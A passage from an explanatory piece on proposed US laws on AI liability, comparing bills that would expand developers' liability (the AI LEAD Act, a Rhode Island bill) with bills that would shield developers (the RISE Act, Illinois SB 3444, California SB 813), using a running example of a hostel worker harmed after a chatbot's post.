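American legislators have proposed both expanding and limiting liability for AI. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective ones. This would help the worker answer the argument that a chatbot's output is not a product, but the worker would still have to prove that the post led to the attack. A 2025 Rhode Island bill would have made developers strictly liable to people other than the user for some conduct that would be a tort if a human had done it, but those people would still have had to prove causation.

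Other bills would protect developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would give them immunity for errors when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided they publish specified technical information. An Illinois bill from 2026, SB 3444, would shield developers from liability for some very large harms if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Supporters of such protections argue that developers can't offer useful tools if a single misuse could bankrupt them. This is a real concern for small companies, but immunity leaves the victims of a disaster to bear the cost. Requiring developers to carry insurance would address the same concern and still compensate victims.

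California's SB 813 proposed almost the reverse of the EU's approach. If a private body designated by the attorney general had certified an AI system, courts would presume that the system's developer was not liable, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. The plaintiff could rebut the presumption, but would probably need evidence from the developer's files. The bill would reward developers for submitting to outside checks before anyone was hurt. But if the certifier made a mistake, the hostel worker would have to prove how the post led to the attack and why the certified system should not have been trusted.
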